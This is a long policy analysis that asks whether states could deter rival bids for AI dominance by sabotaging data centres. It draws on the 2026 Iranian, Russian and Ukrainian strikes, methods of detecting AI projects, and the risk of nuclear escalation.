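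Of the sites attacked or threatened, Stargate UAE is the closest to frontier AI. It is planned as a 1-gigawatt cluster, nearly as large as Colossus 2, and would be the first phase of a 5-gigawatt campus. But the site is beside Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops and had already been attacked by Iran. *Iranian strikes force UAE to dismantle plans for its AI mega-campus* (2026), an article in the Iranian newspaper Tehran Times, argues that the UAE made such projects targets by giving bases and logistical help to Iran's enemies. It does not claim that Iran feared what OpenAI might train there.

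Iran repeated the threat in the autumn but made it conditional. In October its security chief warned that data centres and undersea cables would be targets if the fighting resumed. In late November Mohsen Rezaei, who heads the Supreme National Security Council, told CNN that Iran would strike American-linked data centres in the region if President Trump ordered new attacks. "The heart of the U.S. economy is now right under our feet," he said, as quoted in *Iran threatens US-owned data centers* (Cook, 2026). He predicted the "greatest economic crisis of the century".

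Analysts who spoke to CNN thought that a long campaign could badly hurt the Gulf economies and their reputation as a safe place to invest, but that the American economy would largely escape harm. The six Gulf monarchies have about 115 data centres, according to a consultancy cited in EuroZprávy.cz's *Uvrhneme americkou ekonomiku do nové hospodářské krize, varuje Írán. Je hrozba reálná?*, and the undersea cables through the Strait of Hormuz carry less than 1% of international internet capacity. Gulf News' *Iran threatens to turn America’s AI boom into an economic nightmare* notes that Rezaei offered no evidence for his prediction and that the Gulf states have shown they can intercept many attacks. It adds that the United States should account for about half of the world's data-centre market by 2030.

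The threat to damage some buildings is believable, since Iran has already done that. But Rezaei wants to influence Washington, which is harder to persuade because most of the harm would fall on the UAE, Saudi Arabia and their neighbours.

### Russia's campaign against Ukrainian data centres

Russia stepped up its strikes on Ukrainian data centres and telecommunications sites in mid-September 2026. It had never hit so many in such a short time, according to a Guardian report relayed by 444's *Internetszolgáltatók és adatközpontok elleni támadásokkal próbálják megbénítani Ukrajna digitális gazdaságát az oroszok* (2026). On 23 and 24 September, about 100,000 households in and around Kyiv temporarily lost internet access. On 25 September, a drone hit the offices of Datagroup, one of Ukraine's largest telecommunications companies, in central Kyiv, killing four people.

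Russia's defence ministry confirmed many of the strikes and gave a military reason for each. *Поражен крупный центр обработки данных ВСУ* (2026), from the Russian technology site CNews, lists several of these strikes. The November entry comes from *Российские "Герани" поразили серверные помещения украинского ЦОД "МКМ Телеком"*, a report by the state broadcaster Вести.ru.

| When | Site | Military purpose, according to Russia |
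|---|---|---|
| September | De Novo, Kyiv | Processing intelligence for the Ukrainian armed forces |
| September | New-Telco | Exchanging internet traffic for the Ukrainian defence ministry |
| September | United DC | International communications for Ukraine's security services |
| Late September | Vodafone and Omega Telecom, Kyiv | High-speed internet for the armed forces |
| Early October | A data centre of Ukrsibbank, Kyiv | Collecting, processing and storing intelligence |
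| November | MKM Telecom | Military logistics and communications |
| 2 December | A data centre in Dnipro | Internet links for handling intelligence and satellite images |

These claims come from one side in the war, and Ukraine rejects them. Its foreign minister, Andrii Sybiha, called the data centres "crucial civilian infrastructure" that carries warnings of incoming missiles and drones. President Volodymyr Zelensky said that for Russia "all ordinary life is simply a target" and asked other countries to respond.

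The Institute for the Study of War, an American research group, judged that Russia wanted to undermine Ukraine's economy and the digital services that civilians use every day. It saw the campaign as a search for "alternative mechanisms of victory" after Russia's ground offensives of 2026 had fallen short. РБК-Україна's *Пошуки альтернативної "перемоги"* (2026) reports this assessment and says that Ukrainian authorities found no sign of damage to the communications of the armed forces or any state body. Ukraine would have good reason to hide such damage, but the disruption visible to outsiders was civilian and included several television channels temporarily going off the air. The headline of Meduza's *Russia called its strikes on Ukrainian data centers a ‘forced digital detox.’* (2026) quotes Russia's own description of the strikes, which would be an odd way to describe an attack on military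 communications.

Several companies lost a building but kept their service running, because they had prepared for an attack. A Russian strike on 23 September destroyed the Kyiv data centre of MiroHost, a web-hosting company. *Наше цифрове життя все більше залежить від дата-центрів. Як ми їх захищаємо?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that only about one customer in 20 was affected, because MiroHost had reserved computing capacity in Poland, Czechia and Slovakia. Cosmonova, whose site Russia hit two days later, kept all its customers' data because it had copies elsewhere. Datagroup also avoided losing data and ran its services from reserve sites. Ukraine has many independent internet providers, so it is hard to cut off a whole city for long by hitting one building.

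Two incidents took place outside the war zone. In September someone set fire to a Starlink satellite station in central Poland that served Ukraine, and local officials called it sabotage linked to Moscow. On 18 October someone tried to set fire to a data centre in Vilnius, and some in Lithuania said Russia had commissioned the attack. CEOBS thinks Starlink equipment was the more likely target. If the suspicions are right, these were peacetime attacks on digital infrastructure, but they were small and covert, and had nothing to do with AI projects.

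### Ukraine's strikes on Yandex and Sberbank

On the night of 8 October, Ukrainian drones set fire to a Yandex data centre in Sasovo, in Russia's Ryazan region. Zelensky confirmed the attack and presented it as retaliation, telling reporters, "They keep hitting our data centers — we responded to them," according to Babel's *Zelensky on the attack on the data center in Russia*. Within days, drones had also hit Yandex's sites in Kaluga and Vladimir. DCD's *Third strike on Yandex data center in Russia* reported the Vladimir strike. On 14 October, drones struck a site at Balakovo, in the Saratov region, belonging to Sberbank, Russia's largest bank, which also develops AI models.

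The Sasovo strike disrupted hundreds of websites and services for about a day, including banks, mobile operators, online shops and the Russian Railways site. Users of the classified-advertising site Avito filed more than 14,000 complaints in 24 hours, which indicates how widely the failure was noticed but not how severe it was. OBOZ.UA's *Завжди відповідаємо дзеркально* reported that a bus company near Moscow stopped selling tickets online and thought repairs might take 24 hours. Users of Yandex's taxi service in Armenia, Belarus, Georgia, Kazakhstan and Serbia also complained.

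Yandex, VK (a social media company) and Sberbank together run 12 large data centres in Russia. Ukraine hit six of them in October, according to LB.ua's *Удари по російських дата-центрах* (2026). The owners acknowledged hits in the Ryazan, Kaluga, Vladimir and Saratov regions. For the Leningrad region, LB.ua cites only failures in VK's services, which are weaker evidence of a hit. TechRadar's *Ukrainian drone strikes hit Russian data centers across six regions* (2026) adds Nizhny Novgorod to the regions hit and names Russia's Federal Tax Service among the organisations affected.

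Accounts conflict about the effects of the Balakovo strike. TechRadar's *Russland ønsker å kamuflere datasentre for å beskytte dem mot bombing* (2026) reports that Sberbank's first deputy chief executive, Alexander Vedyakhin, confirmed the attack but said that all the bank's systems were working normally. LB.ua reports problems at Sberbank and with its AI model GigaChat during the October attacks, but does not tie them to this site. Martin describes Balakovo as still under construction, in which case it could have burned without interrupting any services.

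The Yandex sites matter more for AI. They held the company's three supercomputers, which it used to train its own models. Two were in Sasovo. Martin writes that these machines run on Nvidia A100s, American-designed chips that Russia will struggle to replace, and he expects the strikes to set Russian AI back further. Soon after the first strike, however, Yandex had not said whether the supercomputers were damaged, only that it could not confirm that the equipment at Sasovo was repairable. Stokel-Walker reports damage to AI infrastructure but does not specify which machines.

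Oleg Shakirov, a cyber policy researcher, said in mid-October that nobody really knew the extent of the damage, but he thought it was considerable because two of the data centres were still switched off (mitk.am, *Ինչու են տվյալների կենտրոնների վրա Ուկրաինայի կողմից հարվածները իրական խնդիր*, 2026). Repairs may take months, because Russia must import most of the hardware and sanctions make that slow and expensive.

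Even the complete destruction of the Kaluga campus would have barely affected the global AI race. Martin notes that a Kremlin-aligned university puts Russia three to five years behind the United States and China. Tom's Hardware's *Ukrainian drones strike largest data center in Russia* calls the campus the country's largest, but its capacity is 63 megawatts, roughly a twentieth of Colossus 2's. The stated aim of the attack was to disrupt military planning and communications, according to mitk.am, rather than to set back Russian AI. A senior official familiar with the operation said that Ukraine also wanted to show the Russians that two could play this game.

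Zelensky also suggested that the strikes had reduced Russian bot activity on social media. LB.ua cites Ukrainian analysts who recorded a drop, but other observers soon disputed the claim.

Among those not involved in the fighting, the best-documented objections came from experts. Joseph Jarnecki of the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, thought the strikes probably broke the law of armed conflict and warned of the risk to a world that increasingly depends on digital services. The most visible official response in Europe concerned the suspected sabotage in Poland and Lithuania.

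### Whether retaliation reduced the attacks

Ukraine's strikes are the closest thing to a test of deterrence by punishment. Russia attacked, Ukraine hit back at the same kind of target, and Zelensky said that Ukraine always responds in kind. This implied that Ukraine would leave Russian data centres alone if Russia stopped. Ukraine's strikes also probably hurt Russia more than Russia's hurt Ukraine, because so many Russian services depend on a few companies. Zelensky made this point in an interview with The Sun.

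Russia continued its attacks, and by 13 October the Russian press was presenting new strikes on Kyiv as retaliation for the attack on Yandex, as in AiF's *Ответ Зеленскому трясёт Киев* (2026). Russian forces hit five Ukrainian data centres in October, according to *ВС России за октябрь поразили пять дата-центров на Украине* (2026), a monthly tally by the state outlet RT. They claimed further strikes in late November and on 2 December. Each government said its attacks were a response to the other's attacks or to the other's military use of the data centres.

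Ukraine's attacks on Yandex may have had a modest deterrent effect on how often Russia attacked, but the available figures cannot establish one. CNews names seven data and telecommunications sites that Russia hit in September, almost all in the second half of the month, while RT lists five for the whole of October. On those figures, the rate fell by roughly two thirds between late September and October. But the two lists may not count the same things, since CNews includes a mobile operator's offices. Russia may also have hit its preferred targets first, or found that the attacks achieved little once Ukrainian companies had moved their data abroad. The early October strike on Ukrsibbank's data centre may have come before Ukraine's first attack on Yandex.

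Ukraine and Russia both put more visible effort into making attacks less harmful. Ukraine announced stronger protection for data centres and communications. Russia's digital ministry issued guidance, apparently on 21 October, on anti-drone nets, signal jammers, camouflage and underground construction. One investor told the newspaper Kommersant that protective measures would add 5–10% to a site's cost, while a successful attack could wipe out 87% of its value and stop its work for months.

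President Vladimir Putin also ordered private data centres to set aside 10% of their capacity for Russian information services. If a government commission asks for that capacity, the owner must supply it within 24 hours. Kommersant's sources estimate that customers already occupy nearly 90% of the country's cloud resources, so owners have little to spare. TechRadar reports that Russian companies have begun looking for backup sites in Kazakhstan and Belarus, and some have apparently started to move work there.

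Deterrence might work differently in peacetime. Russia and Ukraine were already bombing each other's industry, so attacking data centres added little to the risk of a wider war, and retaliation in kind was a small part of the harm each was suffering. A government at peace would have much more to lose from a first exchange, which could make it quicker to back down or less willing to attack.

### Whether Iran's threats changed investment

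Iran's threats have not reliably restrained the United States. American forces struck Iran again in July, months after the IRGC named the 18 companies and threatened Stargate UAE. The threats may have made Washington more cautious at other times, but there is no public evidence that they did.

The attacks affected plans in the Gulf. On 11 September, Reuters reported that the UAE was revising the design of its 5-gigawatt AI campus, citing six people familiar with the matter. The original plan was for a single site of about 26 square kilometres. Four of the six said the UAE would now probably build a network of data centres across the country, according to The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*. NDTV Profit's *UAE Rethinks Blueprint For US-Backed AI Hub Amid Iran Attack Fears* adds that officials were also considering air defences, blast-resistant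 concrete, extra power and cooling, and putting some sites underground or inside mountains.

The sources were anonymous, and Reuters could not establish how close the UAE was to a final decision or how much the changes would cost. G42, the Emirati company leading the project, said work was progressing as planned and its details were under continuous review. Construction of the $30 billion first phase was expected to continue with some extra protection. The Tehran Times exaggerated the probable redesign as a retreat, reporting that the UAE was "dismantling" its blueprint.

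OpenAI was expected to take a fifth of the campus's capacity, but more than a year after the announcement it had not signed a lease, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by Tom's Hardware. OpenAI told Reuters that it was making "good progress". The lack of a lease could reflect fear of Iran, or ordinary bargaining over price and timing. Martin writes that the cost of insuring data centres in the region has risen, and he doubts that any cloud company can now honestly promise its Gulf customers that such disruption will not happen again.

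The effect of the threats is hard to separate from that of the strikes. Emirati officials began their review soon after Iran started firing missiles and drones at its neighbours, before the April video named Stargate UAE. The video may have added urgency, but the wrecked AWS sites had already shown that the danger was real. A state that had threatened data centres but never attacked one might have less influence on where companies build.

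The redesign would also weaken later threats, because Iran would have to hit many protected sites instead of one large campus to do the same damage. This is an expensive form of deterrence by denial for the UAE, and it leaves the country's AI ambitions largely intact.

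## Whether an attack would come in time and set the rival back

A state that wanted to stop a rival's bid for AI dominance by attacking its data centres would need to know, early enough to act, whether the chips inside were training a dangerous model. Iran, Russia and Ukraine did not need to know this when they hit data centres, and the locations of their targets were widely known. An attack on a rival's AI project would also have to delay it long enough to change the outcome.

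### What outsiders can see

Large AI data centres are hard to hide. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a study of how well governments could enforce a treaty limiting AI, estimates that satellites can reliably detect data centres down to about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s. Colossus 2 is about 125 times that size. The main visible difference between a data centre and other large buildings is its cooling equipment. Satellites may miss sites below 10 megawatts, and there are many more ordinary buildings that could conceal one.

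Electricity use could also reveal a large data centre. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that 100,000 H100s draw about 130 megawatts, which analysts watching a power grid could notice. But a government might be able to run a large site off the grid, since the reactors on some aircraft carriers produce up to a few hundred megawatts. If the site were underground, outsiders might detect the construction but not know what it was for.

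Investigators can also trace the chips. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that owned them. It attributed about 1.1 million of the rest to China, and the other 3.4 million belonged to smaller companies or unknown owners. But in 2025 Epoch had identified the sites of only 15% of the chips. By September 2026 its map covered 44% of computing capacity. The two percentages measure different things, but the increase suggests that public detection is improving.

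Intelligence agencies can use spies, defectors and intercepted messages to look for hidden data centres. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) also suggests checking the records of companies that supply specialised parts for them, but says inspectors would probably struggle with sites that are both well hidden, for example underwater, and run in strict secrecy.

These methods reveal much less about what the chips are doing. By one estimate from 2023, about 500 data centres worldwide had more than 10 megawatts of capacity, so size alone is not suspicious. The same chips may also do different work at different times, and the building would look the same in satellite images. A Yandex executive quoted by CNews described a system that uses servers to answer users' requests by day and automatically moves some of the servers to training at night, when traffic falls.

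An advance in algorithms is even harder to detect. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) considers secret AI research harder to detect than past secret weapons programmes, because only its chips and data centres have a notable physical footprint, and it needs relatively few chips. If researchers found a way to train the same model with half the computing power, photographs would not reveal the discovery.

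### Four objections, and the replies

In the AI Frontiers critique, the political scientist Jason Ross Arnold gives four reasons to doubt that the United States and China could watch each other well enough for MAIM to work.

**Chips and data centres may be poor guides to progress.** The Chinese company DeepSeek built its R1 model, released in January 2025, with much less money and infrastructure than American companies needed for their leading models. The model surprised senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations. Arnold wants governments to track algorithms, training data, talent and energy as well. Hendrycks and Khoja focus on one activity, the intelligence recursion. This describes the danger more precisely than a count of chips does, but a recursion is harder to see from abroad.

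**Progress may be too fast.** Arnold mentions a "fast takeoff", in which AI reaches superintelligence within minutes, hours or days. Another critic, David Abecassis, thinks a recursion could take days to weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections give months to years. Suppose state B needs six weeks to notice a recursion in state A, four weeks to confirm it and decide what to do, and one week to act. B would have 41 weeks to spare if the recursion took a year, but only two if it took three months. A three-week recursion would finish before B noticed it.

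Hendrycks and Khoja accept that a red line set at a recursion may come too late. In that case, they would use inspections to support an earlier red line, but this works only if the rival has already admitted the inspectors.

**Frontier AI development is spread over many laboratories.** Arnold counts at least a dozen American developers of frontier models, several with more than one site. He thinks spying is easier for China, because American companies are poorly secured and China's government faces fewer limits on how it catches spies at home. The United States benefits from the models that leading Chinese companies release openly, but would find the companies hard to infiltrate. If he is right, China could see American projects better than the United States could see Chinese ones, and deterrence would not be mutual.

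Hendrycks and colleagues expect AI-assisted inspections to help once AI development is less concentrated. Arnold objects that the tools don't exist yet and may come too late. Hendrycks and Khoja say later research on inspections is at an early stage but promising.

**Spying may cause a crisis.** The superpowers tolerated some espionage during the Cold War, but Arnold notes that botched missions sometimes almost led to dangerous escalation. A spy sent to measure a rival's progress may also steal the methods behind it, which would speed up the spy's own side. The rival might spread false information to appear further behind than it is. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that intelligence agencies spy on rivals' technology even when little is at stake, so MAIM would not introduce a new provocation. They do not address the effect of theft on the pace of AI, which works against anyone who hopes that MAIM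 will slow the race.

Their general reply is that such dangers come with any race to superintelligence. That doesn't show that rivals could see a bid for dominance in time, which they must be able to do for MAIM's threat to work.

### False alarms and missed signals

A false alarm means mistaking a harmless project for a bid for dominance. In Arnold's example, the United States sees China stockpiling advanced chips and concludes that it is surging ahead, when China is only preparing a national cloud service. A missed signal is the opposite error, such as failing to notice that Chinese researchers have developed a powerful new kind of model. Without better intelligence, a government can reduce one error only by accepting more of the other.

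False alarms can outnumber real ones even when intelligence is good. Suppose 2 of every 100 large AI sites in a rival country are part of a bid for dominance. B's analysts flag 90% of the dangerous sites, but they also flag 10% of the harmless ones. Of every 100 sites, they flag an average of 1.8 dangerous ones and 9.8 harmless ones, so only about one alarm in six is real.

This changes the earlier arithmetic of when a state would strike. In that example, striking a dangerous project prevented an expected loss of 30 and caused a loss of 25. If there is only a 16% chance that the project is dangerous, the strike prevents an expected loss of about 5. B would gain from striking only if it were at least 83% sure that the project was dangerous. For B to be that sure, its analysts could wrongly flag no more than about 0.4% of harmless sites.

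The more B's leaders fear a rival's success, the less certain they need to be before attacking. If they think that success would be ten times as harmful to them, they gain from striking when they are only 8% sure. They would then act on every alarm in this example, although five out of six are false. The belief that losing the race would be catastrophic therefore makes mistaken attacks more likely, as well as making the threat credible.

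Arnold adds that each side knows the other may reason this way. A state that expects to be attacked because it looks close to superintelligence has a reason to attack first, even if it is not close.

### Why a vague red line weakens the threat

Hendrycks and Khoja agree that a red line at something as undefined as "AGI" would not shape a rival's behaviour, but they think some ambiguity is useful. Laws often rely on loose terms such as "reasonable" and still constrain people. If talks about the red lines failed, early and minor sabotage would show the rival that it had gone too far.

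A court gives its reasons in public, but the victim of covert sabotage may not know which of its actions prompted the attack, or even that it was attacked.

Ambiguity also deters better at the start of a project than near the end. In the earlier example, A stopped if it thought an attack was more than two thirds likely. Suppose A is ten small steps from a dominating AI system and sees a 20% chance of attack at each. At the outset, the chance of at least one attack is 89%, so A doesn't begin if it looks ahead. With four steps left, the chance is 59%, so A carries on.

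A government could reach that point without deciding to seek dominance. MIRI says progress towards recursive self-improvement is already under way and incremental, with each new model speeding up AI researchers a little. Companies take many of these steps for ordinary commercial reasons. By the time a vague threat influenced Washington or Beijing, it might therefore be too weak to stop them.

### Two test cases

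Satellites would show the construction of a large new campus, and B would probably have a year or more to respond, but it would struggle to find out what the campus was for. An early attack would come before anyone had trained a model there, while a late one might disrupt hospitals, banks or other customers that had begun to use the site. B could avoid the question of purpose by making size the red line, as MIRI's proposal to limit the concentration of chips would do.

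A company could make a fast software advance inside data centres it already owns, without a new building, chip order or power line. MIRI points out that developers have trouble predicting what a new model will be able to do, and that its abilities can improve considerably after the main training. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* says that large training runs could be fairly easy to sabotage, but that if a dangerous ability needs only a little further training of an existing model, other countries may get almost no warning. They might first learn of it from a spy or from its effects.

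The threat therefore seems easier to apply to a new campus than to a recursion, the event that Hendrycks and Khoja most want to deter. A recursion that used a huge fleet of AI systems would need many chips, though, and B would probably know where most of them were. B might even notice that the company had less capacity to sell to customers. But it would still have to distinguish a recursion from other heavy use of the chips, perhaps within weeks.

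*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* defines a country's "breakout time" as the time it needs to advance secretly beyond the permitted level, and argues that rivals must be able to detect the advance and respond within that time. Rivals could agree to more monitoring, as countries did for military activity in the Treaty on Open Skies, or lengthen the breakout time by dismantling data centres and chip factories. Either measure would help with both test cases, but would make the arrangement more like a negotiated limit on AI than it would be if each state acted alone in a standoff.

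### What a strike destroys and what survives

A successful strike on an AI data centre destroys chips and buildings and takes the site out of use. As MIRI notes, developers can go back to an earlier saved version of a model after sabotage, so they may lose only the training done since then. They would lose much more if the only copies were on the site, as some AWS customers in the Gulf found with their own data. A developer that took the threat seriously would keep copies elsewhere.

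Most of what the developer has learned would survive an attack. Its staff would still know how to build the model, and its code and finished models could be running in several places. *Against racing to AGI* adds that progress in algorithms and chips would continue, because it does not depend on computing clusters in any particular place. It concludes that deterrence could probably slow AI but not halt it permanently.

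Even the hardware may survive an attack. The New Indian Express' *Ukraine's strikes on Russian data centers disrupt key services* reports that most experts expected repairs to take months, if not years. One of them, the internet-freedom activist Mikhail Klimarev, said the strikes had put Russia "far behind in the AI race". Later in October, CNews reported that Yandex said all three of its supercomputers were undamaged and that it was installing them at new sites. Yandex gave no restart date and had an obvious interest in playing down the damage. If its statement is true, the strikes interrupted its AI training without destroying the machines it relied on most.

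An interruption would still set the rival back, because AI hardware quickly becomes outdated. Yandex's most powerful supercomputer fell from 19th in the world in November 2021 to 101st in June 2026. Several months offline would use up a noticeable part of a machine's useful life.

### Redundancy, dispersal and going underground

Spare capacity limits the effect of an attack only if the attack leaves it intact. Yandex had rehearsed the loss of one of its six data centres, according to The New Indian Express, but Ukraine hit three in four days. The former head of Yandex Ukraine estimates that about 80% of Russia's data centres are in or near Moscow (The Kyiv Independent, *Russian ministry recommends underground data centers following Ukrainian drone strikes*). Ukraine's internet is much more dispersed. A representative of a Ukrainian internet exchange said Russia would have to strike "a hundred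 different sites" continuously to cut it off (The Kyiv Independent, *Why Russia's war on Ukraine's data centers could backfire on Moscow*, 2026).

Ordinary internet services are easier to spread across several sites than AI training is. But if the largest training runs outgrow any single site, as Epoch AI projects, developers will have to learn to train across more than one for commercial reasons. An attacker would then have to hit more sites to cause the same delay.

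Russia's digital ministry issued guidance in October that sorts data centres into three tiers. The Insider's *Russian government urges strategic data centers to move underground* describes the tiers, and *Стратегические российские дата-центры предложили прятать под землёй* (2026), from the Russian technology site iXBT, gives the preferred location for each.

| Tier | Which data centres | Preferred location |
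|---|---|---|
| **K1** | Those whose loss could disrupt government functions for an hour or more | Underground or in bunkers |
| **K2** | Those that support important regional or industry systems | Permanent buildings above ground |
| **K3** | Those whose loss would mainly harm the company that uses them | Ordinary buildings above ground |

Planners should also consider how far new sites are from borders, airfields, energy facilities and transport hubs. All sites should have reinforced structures and backups for critical services. Since the tiers reflect how much the state depends on a site, a company's AI training centre could fall into the lowest tier.

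Companies expect these measures to raise the price of their services by only about 10%, not counting inflation. Building underground costs more and takes time. UA.News' *Russia plans to bury data centers underground* puts the extra cost at 30–40%, which would raise the cost of an ordinary Russian data centre from 1.2–1.3 billion roubles per megawatt to roughly 1.6–1.8 billion. The percentage would be smaller for an AI site full of expensive chips, because the extra money goes on items such as waterproofing and ventilation.

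Size is a bigger obstacle than price to putting data centres underground. Experts cited by UA.News expect Russia to build five to ten underground data centres by 2031, each of 5–10 megawatts. Together they would have 25–100 megawatts, or 2–8% of the capacity of Colossus 2. Such sites could protect government records or copies of finished models, but not a project that needs a frontier campus. This supports Hendrycks and Khoja's claim that frontier data centres are too large and hot to put underground easily, at least for a country with Russia's resources. The United States and China could afford to build more, though a competitive AI company would be reluctant to spend years doing so.

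### How much delay would matter

How long an attack delays a project depends mainly on how much computing power its owner has left. In the following illustration, state A is two months from finishing a training run, has a recent copy of the model stored elsewhere, and is six months ahead of state B. Wildeford and Delaney estimate that the real gap between the United States and China is a matter of months. The calculation assumes that A can divide the work among its remaining chips without loss, and that nobody attacks B.

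| What A has after the strike | Delay | A's position relative to B |
|---|---|---|
| An equally large site, ready within a month | 1 month | 5 months ahead |
| Half of its chips | 2 months | 4 months ahead |
| A tenth of its chips, and a full replacement after a year | 11 months | 5 months behind |
| A tenth of its chips, and no replacements for two years | 18 months | 12 months behind |

The first two delays would probably not save B. If a recursion packed ten years of ordinary research into one, a remaining lead of four months would still be worth more than three years of such research. The longer delays would matter a great deal, because the computing capacity of the world's largest site has been doubling every seven months. At that rate it would triple in 11 months and grow almost sixfold in 18.

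To cause the longer delays, B would have to reach nearly all of A's chips and stop A from replacing them quickly. Sources in iXBT estimate that backup facilities take 6 to 12 months to build in Russia, where equipment is scarce, and the largest American campuses have taken less than two years to build. A's government might also requisition chips from other companies, which would shorten the delay. Hendrycks and Khoja believe that powerful states can also block supplies of the best chips. If so, B might delay A more by combining an attack with a chip blockade than by attacking again, but this would also widen the conflict.

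If an attack were strong enough to put B ahead, A would fear B's project for the same reasons that B had feared A's, and would have little of its own project left to lose. Under MAIM, A could then sabotage B's project. That might stop both projects, but only after two rounds of attacks between major powers.

### Repeated disruption, or projects in hiding

B might not need to destroy anything on that scale. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that states respond to a determined rival with increasingly serious disruptions.

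MIRI draws on two tabletop exercises about advanced AI, in which the American and Chinese teams commonly sabotaged each other's projects in secret. Both sides kept developing AI, but more slowly, and MIRI had not yet seen an exercise in which espionage, cyberattacks or even missile strikes stopped development. MIRI calls this a limited sample, and players who know they are in a game may accept risks that a government would refuse. MIRI also cites the Stuxnet worm, which damaged machines in Iran's nuclear programme but probably affected only 11% of those it could have reached.

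Slower progress could still be worthwhile. If sabotage wasted one month in every four, a two-year project would take 32 months. But if both sides lost the same share of their time, A would stay ahead, and B would need eight months instead of six to catch up. Repeated disruption would then give the world more time without making B any safer from A.

It would also give both sides a reason to hide their projects. Koopmanschap and Barten find that, as the computing power needed for a dangerous system falls, detecting hidden sites is the first part of enforcement to fail. Tracking new chips and monitoring known sites remain workable for longer. *Against racing to AGI* describes how a state that suspects its rival of hiding its best work might wrongly conclude that the work is in a particular data centre and fire missiles at it.

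For now, a threat that drove a frontier project into hiding would probably delay it. To match the computing power of Colossus 2 with sites of 10 megawatts, about the smallest that satellites reliably detect, a state would need roughly 150 of them. It would also have to connect them over long distances, which makes training slower and more expensive. The delay would shrink as better methods reduced the computing power needed for a given result. If that requirement halved every year, a project that filled Colossus 2 would fit into one 10-megawatt site after about seven years. If it halved every six months, that would take less than four years.

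Hendrycks and Khoja think a rival that fortified its project and refused to negotiate would confirm its hostile intentions. That inference became weaker in 2026 because countries can now point to attacks on data centres as a reason to protect their own. Russia is reinforcing data centres against Ukrainian drones, and the UAE may spread out its AI campus because of Iranian missiles. A government that saw a rival move its chips into a bunker would find it harder to tell whether the rival was preparing a bid for dominance or protecting services such as banking.

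## Whether a state would carry out the threat against a nuclear-armed rival

The largest AI data centres are in the United States, and China is probably the state with the most reason to fear them. Each government could damage some of the other's data centres, but doing so with missiles would mean bombing the homeland of a state that could retaliate with nuclear weapons.

In the earlier example of when a state would strike, a wider war was twice as bad for state B as its rival's success, and B gained from striking as long as the chance of war was below 12.5%. If the risk of nuclear escalation makes the war twenty times as bad as the rival's success, the limit falls to 1.25%. Few leaders could be confident that the chance of war was that low after firing missiles at American or Chinese territory.

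Wildeford and Delaney point out that even a cyberattack could be dangerous, because the 2018 American nuclear posture review declared that the United States might answer a sufficiently damaging one with nuclear weapons. Wildeford and Delaney think China's leaders might prefer the risk of American domination to the risk of nuclear war. A missile strike would be more dangerous still. Most Chinese missiles that can reach the continental United States are designed to carry nuclear warheads, so American commanders who saw one coming could not be sure it was conventional.

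A small strike might not escalate, but it would probably not stop the project. If Mazarr is right that neither country could hit enough targets without nuclear weapons, an attack large enough to stop it would have to be nuclear, and hardly anybody expects a government to order that.

### Commitment, and threats that leave something to chance

Thomas Schelling, an American economist whose ideas shaped Cold War strategy, studied how a state can make others believe a threat it would rather not carry out. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), he argued that a state can gain by giving up its freedom to back down. For example, an army that burns the bridge behind it cannot retreat, so its enemy can expect it to fight. In *Arms and Influence* (1966), he discussed the American garrison in West Berlin, which was too small to stop a Soviet invasion. But an attack that killed American soldiers would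 have made it very hard for the United States to stay out of the war.

Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) has no obvious equivalent to the Western garrison in Cold War Berlin. The Soviet Union would have had to start the fighting to take the city, whereas an AI developer only has to keep working, and its rival must attack first. Schelling observed that the advantage often lies with the side that leaves its opponent the last chance to avoid disaster, and under MAIM that side is the developer.

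Schelling also distinguished between deterrence, which means threatening an opponent so that it doesn't start something, and compellence, which means threatening it so that it stops something it is already doing. He thought compellence was usually harder, partly because the opponent has to give way in public. A threat against a new kind of project, such as an intelligence recursion, could still be deterrence, but one against the general build-up of AI would be compellence, because companies are years into it. Wildeford and Delaney think Americans might see talks held under such a threat as giving in to blackmail. Delaney suggests that Washington could save face by saying it was slowing down because of its own worries about safety.

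Rivals can also make commitments that conflict. Wildeford and Delaney describe an option in which the United States promises massive retaliation for any attack on its AI projects. If China has already promised to attack when an American project crosses a certain line, neither government can back down without breaking its word, and a disagreement about where the line lies could start a war that neither wants.

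Schelling argued that when a threat is too terrible to be believed, a state can instead make what he called "the threat that leaves something to chance". A government that would never deliberately start a nuclear war may still take a step that could escalate out of control. The two sides then compete over which is more willing to run the shared risk.

MAIM's escalation ladder could work by accumulating small risks of war. Suppose that each act of sabotage has a 2% chance of leading to war. B's leaders could order one without wanting a war, as long as they accept that 2% risk. The chance that at least one act has led to war is just under 10% after five acts and about 11% after six. If A would give up its project rather than run a risk above 10%, and B would tolerate 20%, A has reason to yield at the sixth act.

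But B runs the same risk as A, and neither knows the other's limit. If each expects the other to give way first, the sabotage continues. Delaney notes that China has issued many "final warnings" with little effect, so American leaders might mistake a real one for a bluff. Gradually escalating attacks would correct that impression, but they would also make war increasingly likely.

### Whether fear of subordination outweighs fear of war

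Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a state would accept great risks to avoid permanent domination. They think pursuing superintelligence could count as an act of war, and sabotaging it as self-defence. In the arithmetic above, the prospect of domination increases B's loss if its rival succeeds. If that loss were ten times as large and the harm from a nuclear war stayed the same, B would gain from striking as long as the chance of war was below about 15%.

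A government might well reason like that about its own survival, but losing the AI race might not mean total defeat. Delaney distinguishes a decisive advantage, with which the United States would almost certainly win any contest, from an overwhelming one, with which it could win while losing almost nothing. If the advantage were only decisive, Washington might still leave China alone. Crushing China would divert resources from a booming economy, end profitable trade and put some American cities at risk if any Chinese nuclear weapons survived. Chinese leaders might also expect to catch up by stealing American models. Expecting either outcome would make waiting more attractive to them than war.

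Russia may have the strongest motive to attack. Delaney writes that it cannot otherwise compete in AI, and Hendrycks and Khoja think a country in its position might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their models. Russia also has a very large nuclear arsenal and little frontier AI to lose. A Russian threat would therefore be easier to believe than a Chinese one, but it would not create mutual deterrence, because Russia has no frontier project for its rivals to threaten in return.

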